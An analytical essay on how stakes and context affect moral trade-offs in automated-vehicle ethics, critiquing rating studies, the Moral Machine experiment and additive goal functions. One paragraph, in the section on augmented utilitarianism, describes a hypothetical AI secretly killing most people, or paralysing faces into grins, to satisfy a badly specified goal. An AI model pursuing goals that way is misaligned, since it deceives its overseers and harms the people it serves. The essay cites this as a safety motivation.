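# How stakes and context change moral trade-offs between harms in machine ethics

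## Harm, stakes and moral weights in machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how automated systems should act when their actions can harm people or break rules that protect them. Some systems already make such trade-offs. For example, software that pairs kidney donors with patients has to balance a patient's age, time in the programme and distance from the transplant centre, among other things (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*). Much of the experimental work concerns automated vehicles, which are cars that drive without a human ready to take over.

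An automated car that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road could cross the solid center line to give the cyclist room, although traffic rules forbid it. In a second situation, the same car's brakes fail in front of a crosswalk, and it must hit one of two pedestrians. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) presented 100 participants with a case of the second kind. The car is empty, the wire to its brakes is defective, and the pedestrians are a cashier and a lawyer.

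How much should injury, distress, damage and lawbreaking count in each case? On the narrow road, the main objection to giving the cyclist room is that it means crossing the solid line. At the crosswalk, the same objection seems almost absurd. It is hard to tell whether lawbreaking counts for less there, or counts just as much but is outweighed by a death.

### Attributes, weights and stakes

An attribute is a feature of an option that may count morally, such as the injury it causes or the law it breaks. An attribute's weight is how much a given change in it affects the overall judgement, such as how much worse an option becomes when a minor injury turns into a severe one. Stakes are the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. A critical scenario has a high probability of serious harm, while a non-critical scenario is an ordinary case with little or no expected harm.

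Researchers define "critical" and "non-critical" situations differently. In the study with the cashier and the lawyer, which collected ratings of how relevant each attribute was, Gros and colleagues distinguished them by probability. Critical situations were life-or-death ones where harm was probable, and non-critical situations were usual driving where it was not. The same group later had participants choose between options in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025). They still referred to a high probability of harm but sorted the scenarios by severity, classing those with serious injury or death as critical and those with minor or no injury as non-critical.

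A car that squeezes past a cyclist at speed creates a small chance of killing someone. This case is non-critical when classified by the probability of harm but critical when classified by severity. A result about "critical" cases in one study therefore may not hold for cases with the same label in another.

### Four kinds of harm

Physical harm is bodily injury to a person or a group. Psychological harm is mental or emotional trauma to the victim or to people close to them. Environmental harm is damage to anything that is not human, including nature, animals and property, and it covers the resulting repair costs. Both the death of a dog and damage to a statue therefore count as environmental harm. Participants in the rating study suggested this category, and about half of them found the original list of attributes incomplete.

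"Legal harm" is a misleading name for the fourth. It does not mean a lawsuit, a fine or an injury to somebody's rights. In these studies it means that the machine's own act breaks the law, and legality is the plainer word. A pedestrian who runs a red light falls under a different attribute, moral responsibility, which is how far the person at risk caused the danger. One line in the choice study does describe legality as the individual's compliance with traffic law, but the levels that participants saw all describe what the car does. Gros and colleagues (2025) divided each harm into four such levels:

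| Kind of harm | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | A light injury, such as a small fracture | A grave injury, such as one that disables | Death |
| Psychological harm | No distress | Momentary fear or nervousness | Short-term trauma, e.g. avoiding the roads for a while | Lasting trauma, e.g. post-traumatic stress disorder |
| Environmental harm | Minimal impact | Minor pollution, light damage to roads or plants | Significant emissions, cracked roads, toppled light poles | Major pollution, large-scale destruction of the surroundings |
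| Legality | Fully legal | Briefly entering a bus-only lane | Speeding by 10–20 km/h in a residential area | Running a red light or driving on the wrong side |

The car commits every breach in the bottom row to avoid an unexpected obstacle, so the scale measures how much people mind a breach that has an excuse. It provides little evidence of how much they would mind a car speeding to save time.

### Why researchers ask the public

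Bonnefon and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for a manufacturer to leave the weights to its engineers, or for a government to leave them to a committee of ethicists. Ethicists have biases and do not always agree: a German national committee could not reach a consensus on whether a car should put its passengers or other road users first. People in the industry know what the cars can do, but they are reluctant to take a position that might alienate customers, and they lean more towards saving passengers than the general population does. Laypeople decide whether anyone adopts the technology. If they are outraged by how the cars settle hard cases, they will keep driving themselves, and the safer cars will not save lives. Pedestrians and cyclists also have a claim to be heard, because they bear part of the risk without having chosen the car.

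These are good reasons to find out what the public thinks, but they do not show that the public is right, and Bonnefon and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They find it promising to consider agreement among experts and agreement among laypeople together. Where experts agree and the public is divided, policy should probably follow the experts and explain why. Where experts reasonably disagree and the public agrees, the public view may settle the matter, provided that it holds up across different experimental designs and does not rest on prejudice. These conditions are demanding, since a preference that changes with the wording of the question would not meet them.

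### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known attempt to collect such preferences is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a car about to crash and chose which of two outcomes they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. This preference conflicts with German guidelines of 2017, which ruled out any distinction by age.

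The experiment is of little use for ordinary driving. Its visitors were self-selected, but its design is a bigger problem. In each dilemma, one group is certain to die and the other is certain to live. The stakes are always high, so the data allow no comparison with lower stakes. No one in the scenarios is merely bruised or frightened, and the only non-human loss is the death of a pet.

The "law" factor in the Moral Machine records only whether the pedestrians cross legally, so it doesn't cover lawbreaking by the car. Gros and colleagues nevertheless compare their low legality ratings in critical scenarios to a low score for the car's action in the Moral Machine. The closest Moral Machine factor is whether the car stays on course or swerves, and swerving is not in itself illegal.

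Awad and colleagues called the certainty of outcomes in the Moral Machine technologically unrealistic, but said they needed it to keep the project tractable. They also argued that society must agree on how to settle such dilemmas, however rarely they occur. That is a fair reply to the complaint that unavoidable crashes are rare, but it gives no guidance on the narrow road, where the harm is only possible and the car can still avoid it. Bonnefon and colleagues, three of whom ran the Moral Machine, describe that case with a car between a cyclist and a truck, which makes one safer and the other less safe whenever it moves sideways in its lane.

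Other everyday choices have even lower stakes. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) begins with a driver who is ten minutes late when the light turns yellow and the main road ahead looks deserted. Veljko Dubljević, a co-author, says in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that accidents often stem from such low-stakes decisions. If he is right, ordinary cases matter for safety as well as courtesy.

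### Dyadic morality and augmented utilitarianism

A study of moral weights also needs to justify its choice of factors. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine's factors had no scientific grounding. The responses don't show whether people spare a child because the child looks vulnerable or because of fair innings, the idea that someone who has lived less of a life has a stronger claim to be spared.

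*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) draws on dyadic morality, a psychological theory that Schein and Gray set out in 2018. On this theory, people judge an act by comparing it with a rough mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable "patient", meaning whoever is on the receiving end. The better the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. The paper concludes that moral judgement cannot depend on outcomes alone, because the template includes the agent and the act. It also concludes that different observers will see different amounts of harm in the same event. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) restates the theory in the notation of causal models, in the hope that AI systems could compute with it.

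Gros and colleagues sort their attributes by the three parts of the template. Injury, distress and fair innings belong to the patient, and legality belongs to the action. The agent is the car, which fits that role only loosely because it has no intentions in the ordinary sense. The attributes under "agent" are the car's arrival time and the cost of repairing it, and no attribute in the list covers carelessness or malice.

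The rest of the structure comes from medical ethics, on the reasoning that a car that must endanger either a child or an adult is like a doctor who has medicine for only one of them. Such medical decisions arise in emergencies, which may explain why the structure left out damage to surroundings until participants asked for it.

Augmented utilitarianism is the framework that connects these ideas. Aliman and Kester (2019) proposed it in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* for a problem very different from traffic. A powerful AI system with a badly stated goal may reach it in a way that nobody wanted. For example, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. They argue that a better goal only partly solves the problem, because a system that aims at human flourishing could secretly kill most people and leave a few unaware survivors who flourish. Such a plan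 scores well because the score depends only on the final state, not on how people today regard the path that leads there.

Aliman and Kester propose that people score the whole transition, from the starting situation through the action to the result, rather than only the outcome, which is what classical utilitarianism judges. They also include the "experiencer", the person in society who imagines or simulates the scenario and evaluates it. The framework therefore considers the agent, as in virtue ethics; the action, as in duty-based ethics; and the outcome, as in utilitarianism. Society chooses the goal and revises it as its values change.

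Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative because it is meant to identify what a society should want a machine to do, given that society's own goals, and to leave open what is right. The label is a little generous, since someone must choose the experiencers (a governance body or a legislature, in the rating study's account) and decide that the machine should maximise expected utility. The group is also inconsistent in how it classifies the framework. The choice study lists augmented utilitarianism among normative frameworks and a few pages later calls it non-normative, while Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, describes it as meta-ethical.

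Because people evaluate an action together with its setting, augmented utilitarianism allows moral weights to vary with context. Crossing a solid line, for example, may carry a different weight beside a cyclist than in front of a crosswalk. But the framework is equally compatible with constant weights, so evidence about whether weights shift would neither confirm nor refute it.

### What an ethical goal function is for

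An ethical goal function turns such evaluations into scores for outcomes, based on their morally relevant attributes, so that a car can compare actions. The car behind the cyclist would predict the outcomes of passing close, waiting and crossing the line. For each, it would estimate the injury, distress, damage, delay and lawbreaking, combine them into one number (in the simplest version, a weighted sum), and take the action with the best score.

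Gros and colleagues claim that an explicit function gives people control over the car's priorities. A car that learns to drive purely from examples may come to favour speed over safety without anyone noticing, because its priorities aren't written down anywhere in the system. With an explicit function, people set the priorities before the car drives. Engineers are responsible for the accuracy of the predictions, and regulators for the choice of weights. After an accident, an investigator can trace the decision to particular weights, and people can change the weights if society's priorities change. This assumes that the predictions are good and that someone has found the right weights.

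In the rating study, the relevance of several attributes, including legality, differed between critical and non-critical scenarios, and Gros and colleagues inferred that the weights might have to differ too. A designer who took every weight from crash dilemmas could end up with a car that almost ignores solid lines on any road. Weights taken only from quiet traffic could instead make the car hesitate to cross a solid line when doing so would save a life.

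## What it means for a moral weight to change

An attribute can matter far more in one case than in another while its weight in the goal function stays the same. So the fact that an attribute matters more in critical scenarios than in non-critical ones doesn't by itself mean that a car needs different weights for the two.

### The additive formula

Gros and colleagues write the weighted sum as:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

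The symbol x stands for a state of the world, such as the situation after the car has crossed the solid line. Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, for instance "light injury" for physical harm. The function uᵢ turns this level into a number, so the function for physical harm fixes how much worse a death is than a light injury. The weight wᵢ converts the numbers for different attributes into a common unit, and Σ adds the weighted numbers to give the total score, U(x).

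Decision analysts, who help people choose between options judged on several criteria, have used the same formula for decades. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (2021) proposes related functions for automated cars. A government, manufacturer or passenger can adjust these functions to fit a preferred ethical view.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose physical harm has a weight of 100 and its function ranges from 0 for no injury, through −0.01 for a minor injury, to −1 for a death. Suppose legality has a weight of 5, and its function is 0 for a lawful act and −1 for a violation. The weighted score is then −1 for a minor injury, −100 for a death and −5 for a legal violation.

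### The range effect

Suppose that the car will give the cyclist a minor injury unless it crosses the solid line. Staying in the lane carries a penalty of 1 and crossing carries a penalty of 5, so the car stays. If staying would kill the cyclist, its penalty is 100, while the penalty for crossing is still 5, so the car crosses. Legality accounts for 5 of the 6 penalty points in the first case (83 per cent) and 5 of the 105 in the second (less than 5 per cent). Its weight is 5 in both cases, but its share falls because the gap between the levels of physical harm grows. This range effect could lead someone who saw only the percentages to conclude that legality had lost nearly all its weight.

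Likelihood works the same way as severity. If the formula multiplies each harm by its probability, a death with probability p counts as 100p, and the car should cross the line once p exceeds 5 per cent. A study can therefore produce a range effect whether it defines critical scenarios by severity or by probability.

Decision analysts handle the problem with swing weights. A swing is the change from the worst to the best level of an attribute, usually among the available options, and the swing weight is the value of that whole change. By convention the largest swing often gets 100 points. In the minor-injury case legality gets 100 and physical harm 20; in the fatal case physical harm gets 100 and legality 5. The swing weights have changed drastically although no wᵢ has. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives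 the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a lot to them, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should get a low swing weight because it hardly helps them choose.

The question "How important is legality?" has no definite answer until someone specifies a change in legality and a change in something else to compare it with. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, makes this objection to asking whether saving money or saving lives matters more. He considers that question meaningless, even though people can answer it, and would instead ask how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average. He treats weights as exchange rates between criteria. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, likewise defines a trade-off by how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another.

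Research on automated vehicles has not always asked in this way. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, List and colleagues (2021) had 19 experts give importance points to 21 harms and benefits. The experts could use any scale, and the researchers then rescaled each person's points to total 100. This made the experts' answers comparable, but the items were broad headings, such as deaths on the road and time lost in traffic jams, with no number of deaths or hours attached.

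The error can reverse a decision. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) includes an example of a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches these prices over a scale from 0 to 10 and leaves the weights alone, the cheapest car wins with 7 points and the most expensive gets 3 (Monat prints 0.3, but his own figures add up to 3). Yet the most expensive car is the best in every respect except price, and it costs only $200 more than the cheapest. To correct the error when the new scale covers a range r of an original range R, the analyst should multiply the weight by r/R and then rescale the weights to a common total. In the example of the car and the cyclist, this rule cuts the 100 points for physical harm to 1 when nothing worse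 than a minor injury can happen.

People rarely make the full correction when an attribute's range changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of eliciting weights. Direct importance ratings did not change with the range, while swing weights and trade-off judgements changed, but by less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested. Monat gives an average of 0.34 for that study, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full correction.

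These findings suggest that a shift in relevance ratings, the 1-to-5 scores that people give an attribute in a particular case, might reflect a real change in moral weight. Legality scores lower in life-or-death cases, and the obvious objection is that this happens only because the physical harm there is so much greater. But if importance ratings barely respond to the range, the greater harm should explain little of the drop.

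I doubt that this rescues the ratings.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (1978), concluded that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance and don't revise it for a trivial change in the options. The change from a bruise to a death is not trivial, and a relevance rating concerns one described scenario rather than cars or flats in general, so a shift in such ratings could come from the range, the weights or both.

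### Other reasons why answers change

A badly chosen value function can also make a weight appear to change. In the simplest version of the formula, each uᵢ is linear. Suppose a researcher codes no injury, light injury, grave injury and death as 0, 1, 2 and 3, while people rate their badness as 0, 1, 30 and 100. In ordinary scenarios, where the choice is between no injury and a light one, one step on the researcher's scale adds 1 point of badness. In critical scenarios, where the choice is between grave injury and death, one step adds 70. The weight of physical harm therefore appears to be 70 times as large in critical scenarios, although people's valuations are the same in both.

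A real change of weight is an interaction, meaning that the exchange rate between two attributes depends on the level of a third. Suppose the penalty is 4 points for toppling a light pole and 5 for breaking the law. People would then rather topple the pole, and under the additive formula they would do so however badly anyone is hurt. But if the penalty for breaking the law is 5 when nobody can be seriously hurt and only 2 when somebody may die, they would rather break the law in the second case. No single set of weights reproduces both choices, so a car meant to follow these people needs a separate set for each kind of case or an extra term for the combination of legality and physical harm.

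Under lexical priority, there is no exchange rate between the leading attribute and the others. The leading attribute decides first, and the others count only in a tie. The German ethics code for automated driving has this form on a strict reading. Dubljević and colleagues quote its statement that "protection of individuals takes precedence over all utilitarian considerations" and complain that the code does not explain how to implement it. If physical harm has lexical priority, legality can settle any case in which the options are equally dangerous but has no influence when one option is more dangerous, even though the rule is the same in both cases.

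With only a few levels of injury, a large weight produces the same choices as lexical priority. If all the other attributes together can add at most 30 penalty points, a one-level increase in injury that adds 31 always outweighs them. The two methods can differ when probabilities are small. A one-in-a-million extra chance of a bruise barely changes a weighted sum, but under strict lexical priority the car cannot accept that chance for any saving in time or property. Since two manoeuvres are almost never exactly equally dangerous, legality would then almost never affect the car's choice on a real road.

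A rule may also apply only up to a certain level of stakes. Under the additive formula, a violation still counts 5 points against an action that saves a life, but the life counts for more. Under a threshold rule, the violation counts for nothing once the stakes are high enough, so the car should not accept even a scratched bumper to avoid it. Some moral philosophers defend duties with such a limit. The British guidance uses a threshold differently, to discard options that fail a minimum standard before any weighting begins. A car could discard every action with more than a given risk of death and compare the rest using constant weights.

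Finally, people may answer less consistently when the stakes are high, perhaps because they find the scenario upsetting or hard to imagine. Suppose that, all else being equal, 80 per cent of people avoid a violation in ordinary cases and 80 per cent avoid a toppled pole, but both figures drop to 60 per cent in critical cases. Both attributes seem to count for less, but their weight relative to each other has not changed. A standard statistical model of choice cannot by itself distinguish less consistent answers from a fall in every weight.

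### A test for a real change

A researcher can test whether moral weights change by holding the steps in two attributes constant, varying only the stakes, and checking whether the exchange rate between the attributes changes.

Imagine a car whose brakes have failed. It can swerve left into a bus-only lane, which is a violation, or right into a light pole. Its passenger will suffer the same injury either way. If h is the cost of that injury, the additive formula gives:

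U(left) = −h − 5

U(right) = −h − 4

The difference is 1 point in favour of the pole, whether h is 0, 1 or 100, because the injury appears on both sides and cancels out. If people reliably choose the pole when the passenger will be bruised and the bus lane when the passenger will die, the range of physical harm cannot be the reason.

A single choice can miss a smaller shift, so the researcher needs to find the point where people are indifferent between the options. Morton describes raising the price of a cheap, small flat until a buyer who preferred it to an expensive, roomy one no longer minds which to take. In the car case, the researcher would raise the repair bill for the pole. If people accept up to €2,000 of damage to keep out of the bus lane when the passenger will be unhurt, but only €500 when the passenger will die, legality has lost three-quarters of its value relative to property.

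An exchange rate is a ratio, so the weight on property damage may still have risen while the weight on legality stayed the same. A third attribute, such as delay, helps show which weight changed. If the rate between legality and delay shifts by the same factor while the rate between property damage and delay holds steady, the natural interpretation is that the weight on legality changed.

The possible explanations lead to different results:

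| Explanation | Rate between legality and damage as the stakes rise | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Range effect | Constant | Physical harm outweighs legality only where its levels lie far enough apart |
| Interaction | Moves | A gradual or sudden shift over several levels of stakes |
| Lexical priority of physical harm | Constant | No saving in damage makes up for even a tiny extra risk of injury |
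| Threshold for legality | Constant, then drops to zero | People accept no damage at all to avoid a violation above the threshold |
| Less consistent answers | Constant | Choices drift towards 50:50 for every attribute |

A threshold is a special case of an interaction. A study needs at least three levels of stakes, and preferably more, to distinguish a threshold from a gradual decline.

### Preferential independence

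The exchange rate stays constant under a condition called preferential independence. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a set of attributes preferentially independent of the attributes outside it if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the set does not depend on the levels of the other attributes. For the car, legality and damage are preferentially independent of physical harm if people rank every combination of violation and damage in the same order, whether the passenger is unharmed or dies. Keeney also defines a stronger condition, utility independence, which requires the same of people's rankings of gambles. It matters when stakes vary in probability.

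Every additive formula with constant weights implies preferential independence, whatever its weights and the shape of its value functions. A reliable shift in the exchange rate therefore rules out all such formulas for those attributes. Conversely, if at least three attributes matter and every subset of them is preferentially independent of the others, then under some technical conditions some additive formula fits the person's preferences.

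Independence often fails for ordinary reasons. Morton imagines a house buyer who values extra space in a cheap house, because there is money left for parties, but sees it only as more cleaning in an expensive one. Another buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, and cares little about one once she has the other. In this second case, the analyst can repair the model by replacing both criteria with the more basic one behind them, somewhere to exercise. According to the British guidance, a practical warning sign is that people asked to score an option on one criterion say the score depends on another criterion.

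The same problem can arise with the attributes in machine ethics. A pedestrian who dies cannot develop lasting trauma, so distress to the victim should count for less in fatal cases, although the distress of relatives may count for more. The exchange rate between psychological harm and legality could therefore shift even if people care about trauma as much as before. Legality may also overlap with physical harm. If people dislike speeding mainly because it endangers others, they can infer some danger from a violation when the scenario leaves the outcome open, but much less once it states who dies. As with the park and the pool, both attributes may reflect a more basic one, safety.

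The case of the failed brakes also leaves out a common reason for excusing a violation, which is that it saves somebody. Swerving into the bus lane protects the passenger no better than hitting the pole would. To include this reason, a researcher can have both manoeuvres spare a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise hit, and vary whether that pedestrian would have been bruised or killed. The two options still differ only in violation and damage, so a shift in their exchange rate would show that people give a violation less weight when it prevents something worse.

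## Ratings of what matters in critical and ordinary driving

The suggestion that a car needs different weights for crashes and for ordinary driving comes from an experiment by Gros and colleagues. They asked 100 participants how relevant each attribute was to the car's decision in a series of traffic scenarios, but did not measure exchange rates between the attributes. The experiment was mainly a test of a method for finding the right attributes, and the comparison between critical and non-critical scenarios was an addition.

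The researchers recruited students and staff on campus and paid each participant €10. Seventy-three were aged 18 to 24 and the other 27 were 25 to 34. They acted as the "experiencers" of augmented utilitarianism. Gros and colleagues call the sample potentially biased and leave it to legislators to decide which attributes a car should use.

### Ten attributes from medical ethics

Gros and colleagues took their starting list of considerations from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Doctors who allocate a scarce treatment consider how badly a patient needs it, what it costs and whether the allocation is fair. Gros and colleagues adapted these considerations to traffic. They replaced the harm a patient suffers without treatment with physical and psychological harm to a person on the road and that person's perceived vulnerability, for instance because of a disability.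 They replaced the cost of treatment with the car's late arrival and its repair bill. They call the repair bill "self-preservation", although the car in their printed examples is empty and only its material value is at stake.

Moral responsibility, legality, fair innings and a lottery are the four attributes based on fairness. Some people argue that patients who smoked or refused a vaccine have a weaker claim to care, and moral responsibility applies the same reasoning to a pedestrian who crosses without looking. The lottery chooses at random when there is no important difference between the people at risk. The tenth attribute, social status, reflects the idea that society might prioritize especially useful people, such as health workers. Gros and colleagues knew that some of these ideas were controversial and included them so that participants could reject them.

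Each attribute is a reason for treating people differently. One feature of a person, such as being a child, can involve several of these reasons, so the researchers varied the features and had participants rate the reasons. The eleven features were family status, gender, being a child, being old, disability, profession, the legality of the car's action, the use of a lottery, the pedestrian's responsibility, damage to the car and delay. The paper's abstract mentions eleven attributes, but the results cover ten.

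### The paired scenarios

Gros and colleagues wrote 22 scenarios, one critical and one non-critical for each feature. The case of the cashier and the lawyer is the critical scenario for profession. The group's follow-up paper, *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), describes a non-critical scenario. An empty car drives down a narrow one-way road with a pedestrian on each sidewalk, one of them in a wheelchair. The car can keep to one side or slow down.

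These scenarios differ in more than their stakes. At the crosswalk, the brakes have failed, and the car must act at once and will hit one person or the other. On the narrow road, the brakes work, and slowing down protects both pedestrians and causes only a short delay. If people rate an attribute differently in the two cases, the reason may be the probability of harm, the urgency, the brake failure or the range of available actions.

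After each scenario, participants rated all ten attributes from 1 ("not at all" relevant) to 5 ("completely") and explained their answers in writing. They could also add and rate an attribute of their own. At the end, they said whether the list fully described how a car should decide.

Participants also said whether each scenario seemed critical to them. The follow-up reports these answers for a group of 103 people who saw the scenarios as drawings with text. This group's means are so close to those of the rating study that it is almost certainly the same sample with three people added. Answers about critical scenarios agreed with the researchers' label 83 per cent of the time, but answers about non-critical ones did so only 60 per cent of the time. Many participants evidently did not see the "ordinary" cases as ordinary. The two papers also describe the question differently. The first says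 that participants could define "critical" for themselves, while the follow-up quotes a question that defines it as a high probability of harm.

### The ten ratings

The table gives the mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. A larger standard deviation means that participants disagreed more.

| Attribute | Non-critical | Critical | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.91 (1.40) | 4.61 (0.77) | +0.70 | < 0.001 |
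| Psychological harm | 2.81 (1.35) | 3.69 (1.01) | +0.88 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.27 (1.36) | 3.55 (1.32) | +0.28 | 0.141 |
| Moral responsibility | 2.89 (1.35) | 3.11 (1.32) | +0.22 | 0.282 |
| Fair innings | 2.59 (1.59) | 3.08 (1.53) | +0.49 | 0.028 |
| Legality | 3.07 (1.37) | 2.42 (1.30) | −0.65 | 0.001 |
| Lottery | 2.03 (1.48) | 2.39 (1.61) | +0.36 | 0.071 |
| Preservation of the car | 3.80 (1.21) | 2.01 (1.22) | −1.79 | < 0.001 |
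| Arrival time | 2.37 (1.29) | 1.99 (1.23) | −0.38 | 0.029 |
| Social status | 1.63 (1.05) | 1.86 (1.22) | +0.23 | 0.219 |

Gros and colleagues count four of these changes as significant: the rises in physical and psychological harm and the falls in legality and preservation of the car. Preservation of the car changed by far the most, falling from second place in non-critical scenarios to eighth in critical ones. Legality fell from fourth to sixth. Every attribute of the person at risk scored higher in critical scenarios, though some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

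A second group of 101 people, studied about a year apart from the first, saw 3D animations of the scenarios. Their ratings of the same four attributes changed in the same directions as the first group's, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, although both groups came from a university. The size of the changes is less certain. In the second group, the rating for legality fell only from 3.15 to 2.83, about half the drop in the first group, and the rating for preservation of the car fell from 3.11 to 2.34.

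### Reasons behind the ratings

According to participants' written explanations, psychological harm came second in critical scenarios mainly because of family status. One participant wrote that the death of a man with a family would probably distress more people than the death of a man without one. The high rating therefore mostly reflects concern about grief among those left behind, and is weak evidence of how much participants cared about the fear or trauma of the person in front of the car.

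Participants rated perceived vulnerability highly because they thought people with disabilities were less able to get out of the way. But the follow-up defines vulnerability as something not directly linked to physical harm, which applies even when a disabled person would suffer the same injury as anyone else. The participants' reason is about the chance of being hit, so if a car's injury predictions already allow for a slower pedestrian, a separate weight for vulnerability would count the same danger twice.

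Social status and arrival time both received about 2 points in critical scenarios, but for different reasons. Participants overwhelmingly believed that a car should not consider social status at all. They accepted that arrival time matters but thought that safety should come first. Giving both factors the same small weight would therefore misrepresent participants' views. Arrival time needs some weight because a car that ignored it would have little reason to move. The follow-up's definition of delay includes a reminder of this.

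Social status ranked fifth in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suggest that their students were more progressive and that the two samples differed culturally. They also point out that visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose between two outcomes, so some may have picked the less bad one without approving of the reason. A rating scale, by contrast, lets people reject a consideration outright.

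Participants in the rating study gave a lottery a low rating, but still rated it above social status, by 2.39 to 1.86 in critical scenarios. In *Perceptions of moral dilemmas in a virtual reality car simulation*, a car chose between pedestrians by occupation, body size or gender. Most participants were distressed by this principle and said they would rather leave such decisions to chance. People may dislike a random choice in general and still prefer it to a choice based on someone's job.

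### What participants added

Participants who found the list of attributes incomplete most often mentioned the car's surroundings, such as whether a crash would happen in a city or on an empty country road. Gros and colleagues added energy efficiency alongside environmental harm because even an electric car may run on power from fossil fuels.

The table has no score for either addition, so the study provides no evidence on whether environmental harm matters more or less as the stakes rise. The drop in the rating for preserving the car is a poor substitute for that evidence, because damage to the car is the owner's loss, while environmental harm mostly affects others.

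It is also unclear how much was missing. According to the follow-up, only eight people in the group that saw drawings proposed a relevant new attribute. Sixteen suggested variations on existing ones, and fourteen were dissatisfied but unsure what to add.

### From relevance to weight

Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights might change, and then argue that a car should not rely on a fixed hierarchy of attributes. The ratings do not support that step.

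Two people can both rate physical harm 5 and legality 3 but trade off injury against lawbreaking very differently. One might let the car run a red light to spare a pedestrian a bruise, and the other only to prevent a death. The range effect can also change a person's ratings even when their weights stay constant.

A rating may also be low because the attribute is the same for both options. If hitting the cashier and hitting the lawyer are equally lawful, a participant who cares about legality can still reasonably call it irrelevant to that choice. The scores in the table come from a pair of scenarios that Gros and colleagues included specifically about legality. But neither paper describes the pair, so a reader cannot tell which law the car would have broken or what breaking it would have achieved.

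Even if the ratings were weights, only the ratios between them would affect a car's choices. The ratio of legality to physical harm falls from 0.79 in non-critical scenarios to 0.52 in critical ones, but the ratio of legality to preservation of the car rises from 0.81 to 1.20. On these figures, a car in a critical scenario should be more willing to damage itself to stay within the law. This calculation assumes that a 4 means twice as much as a 2, which the 1-to-5 scale does not guarantee. Still, it shows that a claim that legality matters less when lives are at stake should specify which consideration legality is being compared with.

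Ratings are also capped at 5. Physical harm already averages 4.61 in critical scenarios, so its rating could hardly rise even if the injury were much worse. For example, a participant who rates a broken leg 5 cannot rate a death higher.

In their later study of choices between combinations of harms, Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier experiments measured the relevance of each attribute in isolation, not how much it matters relative to others. But they also say that the differences in ratings validated their division of scenarios into critical and non-critical. Those differences are a reason to examine the two kinds of scenario separately, but they don't show that the attributes' weights differ between them. Gros writes in the abstract of her dissertation that the elicitation experiments demonstrate that "moral priorities shift across situations". This is fair if "priorities"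 means what people call relevant, but the ratings don't provide the weights that a goal function needs.

### One score from several scenarios

The scoring makes the comparison harder to interpret. Participants rated every attribute in every scenario, but Gros and colleagues used only the scenarios they considered relevant to an attribute. They averaged the ratings within each scenario and kept the highest average. They wanted to find out whether an attribute is ever relevant, and the maximum works well for that. It is less suitable for comparing the two kinds of scenario, because the highest critical and non-critical scores may come from different pairs.

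In the table, for example, physical harm has a non-critical score of 3.91, slightly above the car's preservation at 3.80, but the two scores come from different situations. The follow-up also gives results for individual scenarios, and the researchers scored both in only one non-critical scenario, which was about damage to the car. There, the group that saw drawings rated the car's preservation well above physical harm (3.81 versus 2.66).

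The rating for fair innings depends just as much on the scenario. The same group rated it 2.42 in the critical scenario with an old person. The score of about 3.1 must therefore come from the scenario with a child, so it does not measure how people think about age in general.

Taking the maximum can make the effect of the stakes look smaller or larger than averaging does. In the follow-up, averaging physical harm over all scenarios gives ratings of 3.58 and 4.54, a gap of 0.96, compared with 0.70 using the maximum. For social status, the gap is 0.09 with averaging and 0.23 with the maximum.

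Legality and preservation of the car avoid this problem because each had only one relevant pair of scenarios. But the drop in the rating for legality, which matters most for the claim about lawbreaking, therefore depends on the wording of two short descriptions. Testing several pairs with different breaches, such as crossing a solid line, speeding or entering a bus lane, would show whether the drop is general.

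### Significance

Gros and colleagues compared the ratings with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the ratings from two groups together, from lowest to highest, and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. The test assumes that the groups are independent, as the follow-up notes when it uses the test to compare people who saw drawings with people who saw animations. But in the rating study, the same people rated both critical and non-critical scenarios. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would have compared each person's critical and non-critical ratings.

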